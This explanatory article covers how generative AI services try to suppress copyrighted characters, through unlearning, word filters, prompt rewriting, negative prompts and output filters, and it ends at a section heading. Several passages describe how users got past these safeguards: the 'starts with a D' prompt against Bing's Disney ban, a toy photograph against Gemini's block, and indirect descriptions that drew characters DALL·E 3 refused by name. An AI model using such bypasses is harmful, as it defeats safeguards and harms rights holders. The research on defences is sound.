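# Suppressing a fictional character in generative AI, and why filtering the output does not remove it

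## What a character is to a generative model, and what suppressing it can mean

Generative AI models learn to produce new text or images by training on very large collections of existing ones, which include a great deal of popular culture. A model that can draw a plumber can therefore usually draw Mario, the Nintendo video-game character, and a model that can write a school story can usually write one about Harry Potter. Many companies that run these models want to prevent this, chiefly because copyright protects the characters and rights holders have begun to sue. A company can block requests for a character, check each result before the user sees it, retrain the model to avoid the character, or leave the character out of the training data.

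Methods for suppressing a character act on different parts of a system. A service may stop showing Mario while the model behind it can still draw him as well as before, and nobody can tell from the pictures alone whether it can. This is possible because of how models produce text and images and what they retain from training.

### How a language model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the procedure. The network first compresses all the text so far into one list of numbers, some thousands of entries long. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token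 a score, z. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here v is the candidate token and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. After "Harry Potter's best friends are Ron and", a model with enough English fiction in its training data will put most of the probability on "Hermione". The numbers the network computes between input and output are its hidden states.

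Training sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion of them. The training program repeatedly takes a small random batch of passages, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. A chapter set at Hogwarts moves a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next batch, about tax law or football, moves the same weights again, so the chapter leaves no record in any one place.

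Aboulalaâ explains that a simpler machine that only stored how often each sequence of words occurred would be useless, because it would give any sentence absent from the training text a probability of zero. A trained network avoids this because it gives similar lists of numbers to contexts with similar continuations, so what it learns in one context carries over to others. This also lets it write a Harry Potter scene that appears in none of the books.

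### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or closely related models. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes their three parts: a text encoder, which is often a language model; a generator that removes noise; and a decoder that produces the pixels.

Given the prompt "Mario riding a bicycle", the text encoder splits it into tokens and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The program then fills a compact grid of numbers, called the latent, with random noise. The generator takes the latent and the embeddings and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent, which it feeds back into the generator. This repeats until the latent is clean, and the decoder then turns it into a picture.

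The words enter the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention. *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025) explains it for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model: one set of numbers computed from the prompt determines where in the image a word's content should appear, and another supplies the visual features to put there. Most systems strengthen the effect of the prompt further with a technique that *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) includes in its account of the process, classifier-free guidance. The generator makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them:

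guided prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger w ties the picture more closely to the words and reduces the variety of results.

During training, the program mixes noise into a captioned picture, and the generator learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. Newer models instead predict a "velocity", the difference between the noise and the clean image. After training on many pictures with "Mario" in the caption, the generator tends to turn noise into a red cap, a moustache and overalls whenever the embedding for "Mario" is present.

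Some image models instead build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that research on protecting characters and other creative work has covered these models far less, so most of the evidence on suppression comes from diffusion models.

### No entry for Spider-Man

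A trained model has no equivalent of a database row that someone can find and delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses this point and uses Spider-Man as one of its main examples. More than thirty computer scientists and legal scholars wrote the paper and published a version of it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. No label in the model marks the weights that produce Spider-Man, and the same weights help to produce other people in red and blue, other masks, and other figures crouching on rooftops.

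A model may still represent a character more in some parts than in others. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for where particular kinds of content enter the image in PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX, three models that each generate images with a stack of similar blocks. They wrote pairs of prompts, such as "the Batman walking through a desert" and "a character walking through a desert", and measured in which blocks the word "Batman" most influenced the image. They then gave those blocks the neutral prompt, gave the rest the original prompt, and had a second AI model check whether Batman still appeared.

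In FLUX, this switch removed copyrighted characters much more readily than animals. A character seems to depend mostly on a few blocks, while a panther depends on more of the model. SANA concentrated its knowledge in a narrow set of blocks, and PixArt-α spread it more widely. Anyone who wants to edit a model can use these findings to decide where to start. But each block takes part in every picture the model makes, and the test changed the text going into the blocks rather than isolating weights used only for Batman.

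### Why a character is harder to suppress than a picture

A company that wants its model to stop reproducing one photograph has a definite target, so it can compare each output with the photograph and flag close matches. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tests. Image tests compute a similarity score and set a high threshold for a match, while text tests look for long runs of identical words.

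Tests for exact copying can easily miss Mario. A watercolour of him on ice skates may match no training image and still be recognisably Mario. Haviv and colleagues show a row of such variations that, to their knowledge, were not in the training data. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) also points out that the training images may show a character in only a few poses, such as standing. Defences built against exact copying are therefore hard to apply to characters.

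A character is a *concept*, something a model can depict or describe in many forms. Bogen and colleagues reach the same view by dividing what a model may contain into three kinds. Observed information is what the training data explicitly includes, such as a sentence with Susan's phone number in it. Latent information is what the model can derive. If one sentence says Carlos was at Susan's party on Thursday and another says Susan's home is in Philadelphia, then Carlos's whereabouts on Thursday are latent. Higher-order concepts, such as Spider-Man, Marie Curie, basketball and Cubism, combine a great deal of both. They concede that there is no sharp line between a complicated piece of latent information and a concept. The distinction that matters in practice is between observed information, which someone can find in a dataset and delete, and the other two kinds.

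Copyright law also protects characters at this level of abstraction. Haviv and colleagues describe American copyright protection as a range from thin to thick. An ordinary product photograph gets thin protection, which covers only near-identical copies, while a well-developed fictional character gets thick protection, which covers the character across stories and formats. Anyone may draw a video-game plumber, since that is only an idea, but a plumber whom people clearly recognise as Mario can infringe even with a new pose, style and costume.

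The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls the consequence for image models the "Snoopy problem", after the dog in the *Peanuts* comic strip. According to the summary on his website, the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely an image model is to copy it. It is hard to get the image generator Midjourney to reproduce a specific painting by Salvador Dalí but easy to get it to produce Snoopy or Mickey Mouse. The training process described above causes this by reinforcing what stays the same from picture to picture. Snoopy's pose and surroundings change, but his white body, his black ears and the name in the caption do not. Those constant, distinctive traits also make the character protectable. Sag found the same effect beyond characters, in Banksy's stencil of a girl with a balloon, a simple image that recurs under a consistent label. The copying therefore comes from repetition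 and consistent naming, and famous characters have more of both than almost anything else.

Text models have a similar problem. Haviv and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced the characters, relationships and fictional worlds of protected books without reusing the original wording. Users don't always need to name a character, because an indirect anchor (a word or description associated with the character) can be enough to make a model produce it.

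A model that suppresses Mario must still produce plumbers, moustaches and red caps as well as it did before. These are the retained concepts, and every method of suppression puts some of them at risk. Answering every request with random noise would avoid Mario but lose all of them, and *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* dismisses that option.

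### Removal and output suppression

Research on making a trained model forget is called machine unlearning. Much of it grew out of European data-protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers asked whether a company could remove one person's data from a finished model without training a new one. Bogen and colleagues argue that when generative models arrived, the field took on a second, very different aim under the same name.

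The original aim of machine unlearning is *removal*, which means making the model as if it had never trained on certain data. In the strict case, the company deletes the data and retrains the model from scratch. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) gives the standard test of how close the approximation must be. Because training involves chance, both unlearning and retraining can produce a range of possible models. For any set of these models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the resulting model which procedure was used.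 Methods have been proven to meet this test mainly for models much simpler than image generators.

Even a perfect removal method needs a list of what to remove, and nobody can say what a complete list for Spider-Man would include. If a company deleted every copyrighted image of him it could find, photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween would remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human figure would probably work, but it would ruin the model. If the company deletes less than that, the new model may still put the character together from the remaining data, as one model trained on openly licensed photographs did with Mickey Mouse.

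The newer aim is *output suppression*, which means making a model or service less likely to show the character, without guaranteeing that the model no longer contains information about it. Bogen and colleagues divide it into two types. A company can change the model by training it further or editing its weights. Or it can leave the model alone and change the system around it, with an input filter that stops or alters requests, an output filter that withholds results, or hidden instructions that accompany every request. These system measures, along with refusals, are the service's guardrails. An output filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so the service still contains information about him even if the model has none.

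Changing a model's weights can look like removal when it only suppresses, and specialists disagree about where the boundary lies. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), sorts methods by what their designers intend. It classes gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model gives it less probability, as removal, but also reports growing evidence that the method works more like suppression. The designers' intention is little help in judging a company's claim about Mario, because a method that leaves the information in the weights has only suppressed it.

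Whether suppression is good enough depends on the complaint. A filter will hardly satisfy a law that requires a company to delete data, and a rights holder who objects to infringing pictures gains little from a deletion if the model can still produce them. There is also a dispute about whether the model itself can be an illegal copy. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who co-wrote the paper by Bogen and colleagues, have argued elsewhere that a model which has memorised a work is a copy of it, and a German court took this view in a case against OpenAI. Haviv and colleagues disagree. They compare the model to an encrypted file whose key nobody holds, which contains all the information in a work but is arguably not a copy. If the German court is right, no guardrail can cure the infringement, because the copy is in the model's weights.

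### Why a clean output proves less than it seems to

Most tests of suppression consist of prompting the model and counting how often the unwanted content appears. Bogen and colleagues object that a model is not equivalent to its outputs. An output shows what the weights did with one prompt, so a new prompt may still bring out information that a thousand test prompts did not.

A model can also produce information that was not in its training data, because prompts carry information too. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without any data about a certain person. A user supplies the person's address and a few demographic facts, and the model combines them with what it learned from similar people to correctly infer the person's state of health. Similarly, a model that had never trained on Spider-Man might draw a passable one from a sufficiently detailed description of the suit. A recognisable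 Spider-Man therefore does not by itself establish that he was in the training data, just as his absence from the outputs does not establish that he is absent from the model.

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that, because a model's weights do not reliably indicate its behaviour, the field should stop worrying about the weights. They would prefer a model that was trained on the unwanted data but provably does not reveal it to one that was never trained on the data but reveals it anyway. In one of their experiments, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights changed the weights as a whole by at most 2 per cent but cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 12 and 82 per cent. Having weights close to those of a retrained model therefore does little to guarantee similar behaviour. Under their proposed standard, which they call output control, a model must give acceptable results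 on what it should retain with probability at least 1 − α, and must fail on what it should forget with probability at least β. Unlike suppression by filter, output control sets a measured target and lets the company meet it by retraining, editing or filtering.

This standard is attractive to a company because a buyer or a court can use a figure such as "at most 5 per cent infringing outputs". But the guarantee holds only for requests like those in the sample behind the figure, and people who want Mario from a service that blocks him will look for requests unlike those. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and point to statistical corrections for shifting conditions. They also leave attempts to recover training data from the weights to separate research. This gap matters for models whose weights anyone can download, because the download does not include the original service's guardrails.

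### Where a company can intervene

GenLaw, a research centre for generative AI and law, divides building a generative system into eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the final adjustment of the model and system, and notes that companies make choices with copyright consequences throughout. A company can suppress a single character in four places. Measures in the first two change the model itself. Measures in the other two leave it unchanged, and Shi and colleagues observe that methods that work on the prompt leave the underlying capability intact. A negative prompt, which is text that the image model is steered away from while it generates, also leaves that capability intact. The table lists it with the request.

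| Place | What the company does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out images or passages with the character and trains a new model | The material that shapes the weights | Related material, from which the model may still assemble the character |
| Weights | Trains the existing model further or edits it | The model's response to requests for the character, and often to unrelated ones | Possibly much of what the model learned about the character |
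| Request | Blocks or rewrites the prompt, or adds a negative prompt | What the model receives | All the weights, and any wording that the block misses |
| Finished output | Checks the image or text and withholds it if it shows the character | What the user sees | The model, which has already produced the character |

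## Blocking the name and rewriting the request

The easiest way to keep a model from drawing Mario is to stop the word "Mario" from reaching it. The simplest input filter compares each prompt with a list of banned words and blocks any prompt that contains one. A company can add a name to the list within minutes of a complaint, without changing the model, and can remove it just as quickly.

In 2023, Microsoft briefly banned the word "Disney" from prompts in its Bing Image Creator. People had been using the tool to make fake film posters with the Disney and Pixar logos, and Disney had reportedly complained. When 404 Media, a technology news site, tested the tool during the ban, Bing rejected "Disney" as a breach of its content policy. But it accepted a prompt for a poster about a mermaid girl with the logo of the world's most popular children's film studio, "that starts with a D and ends with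 a Y". The resulting pictures looked like *The Little Mermaid* and had a slightly blurry Disney logo. Minutes later the ban was gone, and the prompt "Disney" produced Donald Duck and other characters in front of the theme-park castle.

In February 2026, two months after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from Disney, Google began refusing all Disney-related requests in Gemini and its image generator Nano Banana, Android Authority reported. According to Dataconomy, users described getting round the block by uploading a photograph of a Buzz Lightyear toy and asking for a figurine, which meant they did not have to identify the character in the text.

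Word lists also block legitimate requests. "Link", "Woody" and "Goofy" are ordinary English words as well as characters' names. Anyone may draw Cinderella or Thor as long as the result is not Disney's or Marvel's version, but a list that includes those names blocks requests for any version.

### Counting the characters that get through

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a request that omits a character's name still produces the character, and how well two common defences work. The image models in the study are now outdated, but later researchers have reused its list of characters and its measures. The list has 50 well-known characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Mario, Spider-Man, Elsa and Pikachu. Most of the experiments used Playground v2.5, an image model that anyone could download.

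Their first measure, DETECT, is the number of characters out of 50 that a judge recognises in the pictures. A second measure, CONS, estimates whether users still get roughly what they wanted. Another AI model answers a question about each picture, such as "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?", and CONS is the average probability it gives to "yes". Prompts with the correct names scored about 0.75. Names with three letters replaced at random, which mostly led to unrelated pictures, scored 0.33. Because any cartoon mouse gets a full score, CONS may overstate how well a service satisfies users who wanted Mickey himself.

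The judge was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images. To check it, six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures by hand, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority on 82.5 per cent. Agreement fell to 69 per cent when the question named the character to look for. At 82.5 per cent, about nine verdicts in a set of 50 would be wrong, although some of the errors would cancel out in the total. The researchers argue that this does not change the ranking of the methods. That seems fair where methods differ by 15 or 20 characters, but a difference of one or two means little.

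### Words that stand in for the name

Given only a character's name, Playground drew about 60 per cent of the 50 characters. It often drew them without the name too, and the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. To find the strongest of these indirect anchors, the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, write 50 keywords for each character, and descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name. They then ranked the candidates in two main ways.

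One ranking used the image model's own text encoder, which turned the character's name and each candidate into embeddings, a and b. The score was their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A word whose embedding is close to that of "Mario" should affect the generator in a similar way.

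The other ranking counted how often a keyword appeared in the same text as the character's name. The researchers tried several large collections of web text and the captions of LAION-2B, a public set of captioned images. The captions gave the best anchors, probably because image models learn from captions like these. If many captions containing "plumber" also contain "Mario", the model will have learned the word largely from pictures of him.

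The 60-word descriptions produced about 48 per cent of the characters. The top five caption keywords produced nearly as many, and the top twenty produced more. In another set of runs, 50 keywords produced 29.67 characters on average, compared with 30.33 for the names. A word list that blocked all these prompts would have to ban much of the ordinary vocabulary for describing people and clothes.

Misspelling the name, the most obvious way around a word list, worked badly. With one letter changed at random, Playground drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three letters changed it drew one. Describing the character worked better, even on a commercial service. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts with characters' names but drew several of the characters from 60-word descriptions.

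Newer models still respond strongly to names. Wang, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba tested five open models from 2025 and 2026 (*InGuard*, 2026). Without safeguards, prompts that named the cartoon cat Doraemon produced him in 83 to 94 per cent of pictures, depending on the model. For Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, the range was 22 to 67 per cent.

### Rewriting the prompt

A service can avoid refusing requests by having a language model rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI did this with DALL·E. He et al. imitated the system with GPT-4, using instructions that others had extracted from OpenAI's product. These may differ from the real instructions. They forbade mentioning or describing copyrighted characters, even indirectly. GPT-4 had to describe a different character instead, with a different colour, hairstyle or other visible trait.

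GPT-4 rewrote the prompt "Mario" as a request for a fictional character inspired by classic video games, a robust, middle-aged man of Italian descent in a red shirt and blue overalls, with a bushy moustache and a red cap. This removed the name but kept almost everything else about Mario, so the rewritten prompt was in effect an excellent indirect anchor. The task was partly contradictory, because GPT-4 had to stay close to what the user wanted while avoiding the character, and a user who types only "Mario" wants only the character.

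Rewriting cut the number of detected characters from 30.33 to 14.33. CONS rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the longer prompts gave the image model more detail.

To see why some rewrites failed, the researchers counted how many of the five caption keywords most strongly tied to each character appeared in each rewritten prompt. Prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.667 keywords, compared with 0.387 for prompts that avoided it. These anchor words therefore seem to contribute to the failures, but they don't explain all of them. An average of 0.667 means that at least a third of the failed prompts contained none of the five words, so deleting a short list of anchor words from every rewrite would still leave many failures.

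The rest of the description also matters. The researchers generated 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by similarity to the character's name. The closest rewrites produced 20 characters, and the most distant still produced 12. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, found that even the phrase "Italian plumber" seems strongly associated with Mario.

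A stricter rewriter can replace the anchors too. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, have a language model split the prompt into parts such as subject, clothing and colours. Their program compares each phrase with a stock of phrases that suggest protected characters, and treats the highest similarity as the phrase's risk. Starting with the riskiest part, it tries out replacements and scores each one:

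score = λ × (fall in risk) + (1 − λ) × (similarity to the original phrase)

A larger λ puts more weight on safety and less on what the user wrote. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a cheerful plumber fixing a sink in a red cap and blue overalls becomes a smiling technician in a neutral-coloured cap and work uniform. This may well remove Mario, but it also takes the red cap and overalls away from someone who only wanted a plumber. A company has to weigh this kind of damage to retained concepts. Yin and colleagues show examples of such rewrites but do not measure how often the rewrites work without the rest of the system.

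### Steering away from Mario

Adding "without Mario" to a prompt does not help much. *VSF* (2025) points out that models that connect images with text handle negation badly, and the added words put Mario's name back in the prompt. A negative prompt enters the calculation separately, through the guidance formula.

With a negative prompt, the generator's prediction for the unwanted text replaces the prediction that ordinary guidance makes without any text. In simplified notation, the standard rule in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) is:

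e = e(neg) + w × [e(prompt) − e(neg)]

Here e(prompt) is the noise the generator predicts from the user's prompt, e(neg) is the noise it predicts from the negative prompt, and w is the guidance strength. *VSF* gives the same formula for newer models that predict a velocity instead of noise.

A toy example shows what happens in one step. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers that have no separate meaning. Suppose that there are only two, and that the first measures the pull towards a man in work clothes and the second the pull towards Mario's own face and cap. The generator's predictions are:

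| Text | Man in work clothes | Mario's face and cap |
|---|---|---|
| "Videogame plumber" (the prompt) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No text | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "Mario" (the negative prompt) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With w = 3, the strength that He and colleagues used for Playground, ordinary guidance gives:

- man in work clothes: 0.2 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.0
- Mario's face and cap: 0.1 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.6

With "Mario" as the negative prompt, the same step gives:

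- man in work clothes: 0.7 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 1.0
- Mario's face and cap: 0.9 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.0

The pull towards Mario disappears, but the pull towards a man in work clothes also falls by half, because Mario is one and the formula steers away from everything in the negative prediction.

Negative prompting depends on e(neg), the model's own prediction for Mario. If the model had learned nothing about him, the program would have nothing useful to steer away from. So when a negative prompt keeps Mario out of a picture, his absence is no evidence that the model has lost what it learned about him.

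The formula also shows how the method can fail. If the user's prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the two predictions are identical and the bracket is zero. The result is then e("Mario") for any value of w, and the generator draws Mario with less emphasis than usual.

Negative prompts also take effect later than ordinary ones. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) traced which part of the picture each word affected at each step. When the word "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt, its effect was concentrated on a woman's head within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, it did not affect the right place until the eighth step. The generator makes a separate prediction for each prompt from the same noisy picture, so the negative prompt has nothing to act on until a face has begun to appear.

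In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) criticise keeping w constant. The right strength depends on the step and on what has already formed in the image, and they show that a fixed strength can give poor results or fail completely. Their method estimates at each step how likely the partly formed image is to contain the unwanted content, and adjusts the strength accordingly.

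### Using both together

He et al. tried rewriting and negative prompts separately and then together. The results below are averages over three runs on Playground v2.5, and every request began as a character's name. The negative prompt is the fullest one they tried, containing the character's name and five keywords from each of the two rankings.

| Defence | Characters detected (of 50) | CONS |
|---|---|---|
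| None | 30.33 | 0.75 |
| Rewriting | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| Negative prompt | 20.67 | 0.72 |
| Both | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting removes about half of the characters and the negative prompt about a third. If the two worked independently, together they would leave 14.33 × 20.67 / 30.33, or about 9.8 characters, but they leave fewer than half that many. The likely reason is that the guidance formula uses the difference between the predictions for the two prompts, which is small when both contain the name. Once GPT-4 has taken the name out of the user's prompt, the difference is larger and the negative prompt has more effect.

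The wording of the negative prompt matters. The general phrase "copyrighted character" made no difference to requests by name and did not help with rewritten ones. After rewriting, a negative prompt with only the character's name left 7.67 characters, while one with the general phrase and the ten keywords, but no name, left 7.00. A company can therefore help block Mario by adding the keywords that evoke him to the negative prompt.

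Other models gave similar results with both defences on. Stable Diffusion XL went from 33.00 characters to 1.67, DeepFloyd IF from 33.67 to 2.00, and PixArt-α from 24.67 to 4.67. VideoFusion, which generates short videos, was harder to control and fell only from 28.33 to 11.33.

### Working out which character the user means

To put "Mario" in the negative prompt, the service has to detect that the request is about Mario. This is easy if the user types his name. If the user asks for a video-game plumber in a red hat, the service has to connect that description with the character before the image model runs.

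He and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that such a detector existed and always gave the right name. To check this assumption, they tested two simple detectors on 200 descriptions of protected characters and 200 ordinary prompts. For the first, they asked a language model whether the text resembled any copyrighted character. It caught 93.68 per cent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.32 per cent of the ordinary prompts. The second searched a database of character descriptions for similar text. It caught 91.26 per cent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 4.36 per cent of the ordinary prompts.

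These figures would look worse on a real service, where most people don't ask for protected characters. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 prompts describe one. The better detector would catch about 94 of them, but it would also flag about 329 harmless prompts, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A false alarm does limited harm if the service only adds a negative prompt, but much more if it refuses the request.

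Like an output filter, the detector needs its own information about each character, so it can only protect characters it recognises, and these are more likely to be famous. He and colleagues did not test their defences on less popular characters.

### Asking the model to be original

Another method leaves the request mostly unchanged and adds instructions to avoid copying. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, a December 2025 paper from the insurer Munich Re, tested two sets of instructions on the same 50 characters, with people as judges.

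The first adapts chain-of-thought prompting, which has a language model work through a problem in steps. It instructs the image model to imagine a novel interpretation of the character, add a creative twist, and finally make sure that the picture is legally distinct from the original. The second, called task instruction prompting, instructs the model to make an original creation with "inventive shapes, different colors, and fantastical clothing". The researchers also combined these instructions with a negative prompt and simple rewriting that replaces the name with ten keywords. The table gives the percentage of characters that the judges found infringing, so each character counts for two percentage points.

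| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 68 | 78 | 66 |
| Name + chain of thought | 38 | 80 | 62 |
| Name + task instruction | 6 | 72 | 60 |
| Keywords + negative prompt | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Keywords + negative prompt + chain of thought | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Keywords + negative prompt + task instruction | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The instructions work very well on Stable Diffusion 2, the smallest of the three models, but hardly at all on the others while the name remains in the prompt. The researchers suggest that larger models may memorise more. Their procedure may also have contributed, since they compared five versions of the task instruction on Stable Diffusion 2 and kept the one that gave the best balance on that model. In the last two rows, the keywords and the negative prompt already account for most of the improvement, and the instructions improve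 the result by a further two to four characters on the larger models.

"Chain of thought" is also a misleading name. A language model can write out intermediate steps and use them, but these image models cannot examine a finished picture and reconsider it. The extra sentences only change the embeddings that guide the generator. This would explain why task instructions, which describe visible changes, usually did better. The researchers credit the phrase about shapes, colours and clothing. Even so, Pikachu remained recognisable in new clothes, and PixArt produced the tree-like Marvel character Groot with or without a negative prompt and the task instruction.

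With negative prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 produced an empty background for some characters, which avoids infringing copyright but doesn't give users the picture they asked for. The guidance formula may also explain this. If the prompt is a sentence that contains "Mario" and the negative prompt is "Mario", they differ mostly in the wording around the name, which describes nothing in particular. The researchers set w to 7.5, which greatly magnifies that difference.

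### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su start from the legal idea that a distinctive character gets more protection than a generic one. If a service makes many pictures for a prompt such as "a mustachioed character", most of them will show different men with moustaches and a few may look like Mario. The safest choice should be the picture most like the others. They call the method genericization, and choose the picture i with the lowest value of:

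originality(i) = average over all other pictures j of d(i, j)

Here d is the distance between two pictures, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A picture with Mario's cap, gloves and overalls will usually be far from the rest and score high.

If most of the pictures show Mario, the method selects one of him, because he is then the most generic choice. The full system, PREGen, tries to prevent this by rewriting the prompt first. A language model removes the character from the prompt and then writes 20 variations of it, so that no single phrase such as "Italian plumber" can dominate. The image model makes one picture from each variation, with the character's name and five caption keywords as the negative prompt. PREGen then releases the most generic of the 20 pictures.

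The table gives the average number of characters detected out of 50. Its middle column shows the results for the combination of rewriting and a negative prompt that He and colleagues had proposed.

| Request and model | No defence | Rewriting + negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, Playground v2.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Name, PixArt-α | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Name, Stable Diffusion XL | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
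| Description, Playground v2.5 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Description, PixArt-α | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Description, Stable Diffusion XL | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When the user gives a name, PREGen leaves at most half as many characters as the earlier combination. For descriptions, the differences are about one character or less, which is within the variation between runs. The first row also shows why results from different papers shouldn't be compared too closely. With the same model, the same 50 names and no defence, He and colleagues counted 30.33 characters, nine fewer than Chiba-Okabe and Su.

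This method takes extra computing time because the service throws away 19 of every 20 pictures. At the 36.4 seconds a picture that He and colleagues recorded for Stable Diffusion XL on their hardware, one request would take about 12 minutes. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that ten pictures were enough to match or beat the earlier combination. The results also stray further from the details of the request, though they keep the general type of character. Picking the most typical image could also reinforce stereotypes if most of a model's pictures of a doctor or a nurse look the same.

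Like the method in the earlier study, PREGen must be given the right name for the negative prompt, so it does not solve the problem of recognising the character.

### Editing the embeddings instead of the words

The most recent of these methods, *InGuard*, leaves the user's prompt unchanged and checks the embeddings that the image model computes from it. A small classifier uses these embeddings to detect requests for any of five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa or SpongeBob SquarePants. It needs no separate language model because the image model's text encoder has already processed the prompt.

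If the classifier detects Elsa, the program removes the part of the prompt's meaning that points towards her. It takes the embeddings of her name in English and Chinese and calculates P, a matrix that picks out the part of any embedding that lies along those directions. For an embedding p, the edited version is then:

edited p = p − P × p

To avoid damaging the rest of the request, the program first replaces each word in turn and checks how far the prompt moves away from "Elsa". It then makes the strongest edits to the words that make the most difference. In the published examples, the character disappears or is replaced by someone else, while some of the surrounding objects stay recognisable.

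The classifier caught more than 99 per cent of prompts for the five characters. The edits were much less reliable. Across five image models, they made 30 to 68 per cent of unsafe pictures safe, a figure that covers pornography and gore as well as the characters.

The 99 per cent figure also applies only to prompts that name a character directly. Wang and colleagues treat descriptions of lookalikes as harmless, including "a round blue robot animal without ears", which nearly describes Doraemon. In the experiments on Playground, a prompt like that would have counted as a possible indirect anchor.

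These descriptions do not seem to have caused much trouble in the tests. No image model drew any of the five characters in more than 0.07 per cent of cases, or about five pictures, when given 7,501 prompts that did not ask for them, including prompts for lookalikes. But the judge counted only a near-exact likeness as a match and treated doubtful cases as clean. Indirect prompts still work elsewhere. The Russian film site Фильм Про reported in October 2026 that all 15 generators in a test by the start-up VN.ai had drawn protected characters at least once without being given the name.

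The classifier also assigns only one character to each prompt, so if a user asks for Elsa and SpongeBob together, the edit targets only one. Wang and colleagues leave such requests, and deliberately disguised ones, for future work. To catch characters that still appear after the edit, they use a second classifier that checks the image about halfway through generation.

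## Checking the finished image or text before it is shown

A prompt such as "videogame, plumber" contains no protected name for an input filter to find, but the model may well produce a picture of Mario. An output filter checks the picture after the model generates it. A detector scores how likely the picture is to show a protected character, and the user sees it only if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, the service shows a refusal or generates another picture.

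Checking the output catches Mario however the user worded the request, including when the user only wanted a plumber for a leaflet and might otherwise have published Mario by accident. The company doesn't have to change the model, so the concepts it is meant to keep stay intact, and the company can keep the filter when it replaces the model. Adding a character to the filter takes far less computing than retraining an image generator. Once the filter is running, most of the extra computing goes into the check and the pictures that the service makes and throws away.

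Companies disclose little about their filters. Google's usage guidelines mention safeguards for celebrities that apply to both prompts and finished images, according to Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a Sony AI technical report. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3 lists five safety measures, but only the one for rewriting prompts mentions intellectual property.

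Studios can also check AI-generated material themselves. *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a tool from the start-up CopySight that scans images and videos for faces, logos and other protected material, and gives each image or video a "Copy Score". To test it, Cheng used Google's Gemini to make a picture that closely resembled the title character of *The Mandalorian*, a *Star Wars* series.

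### How a detector recognises a character

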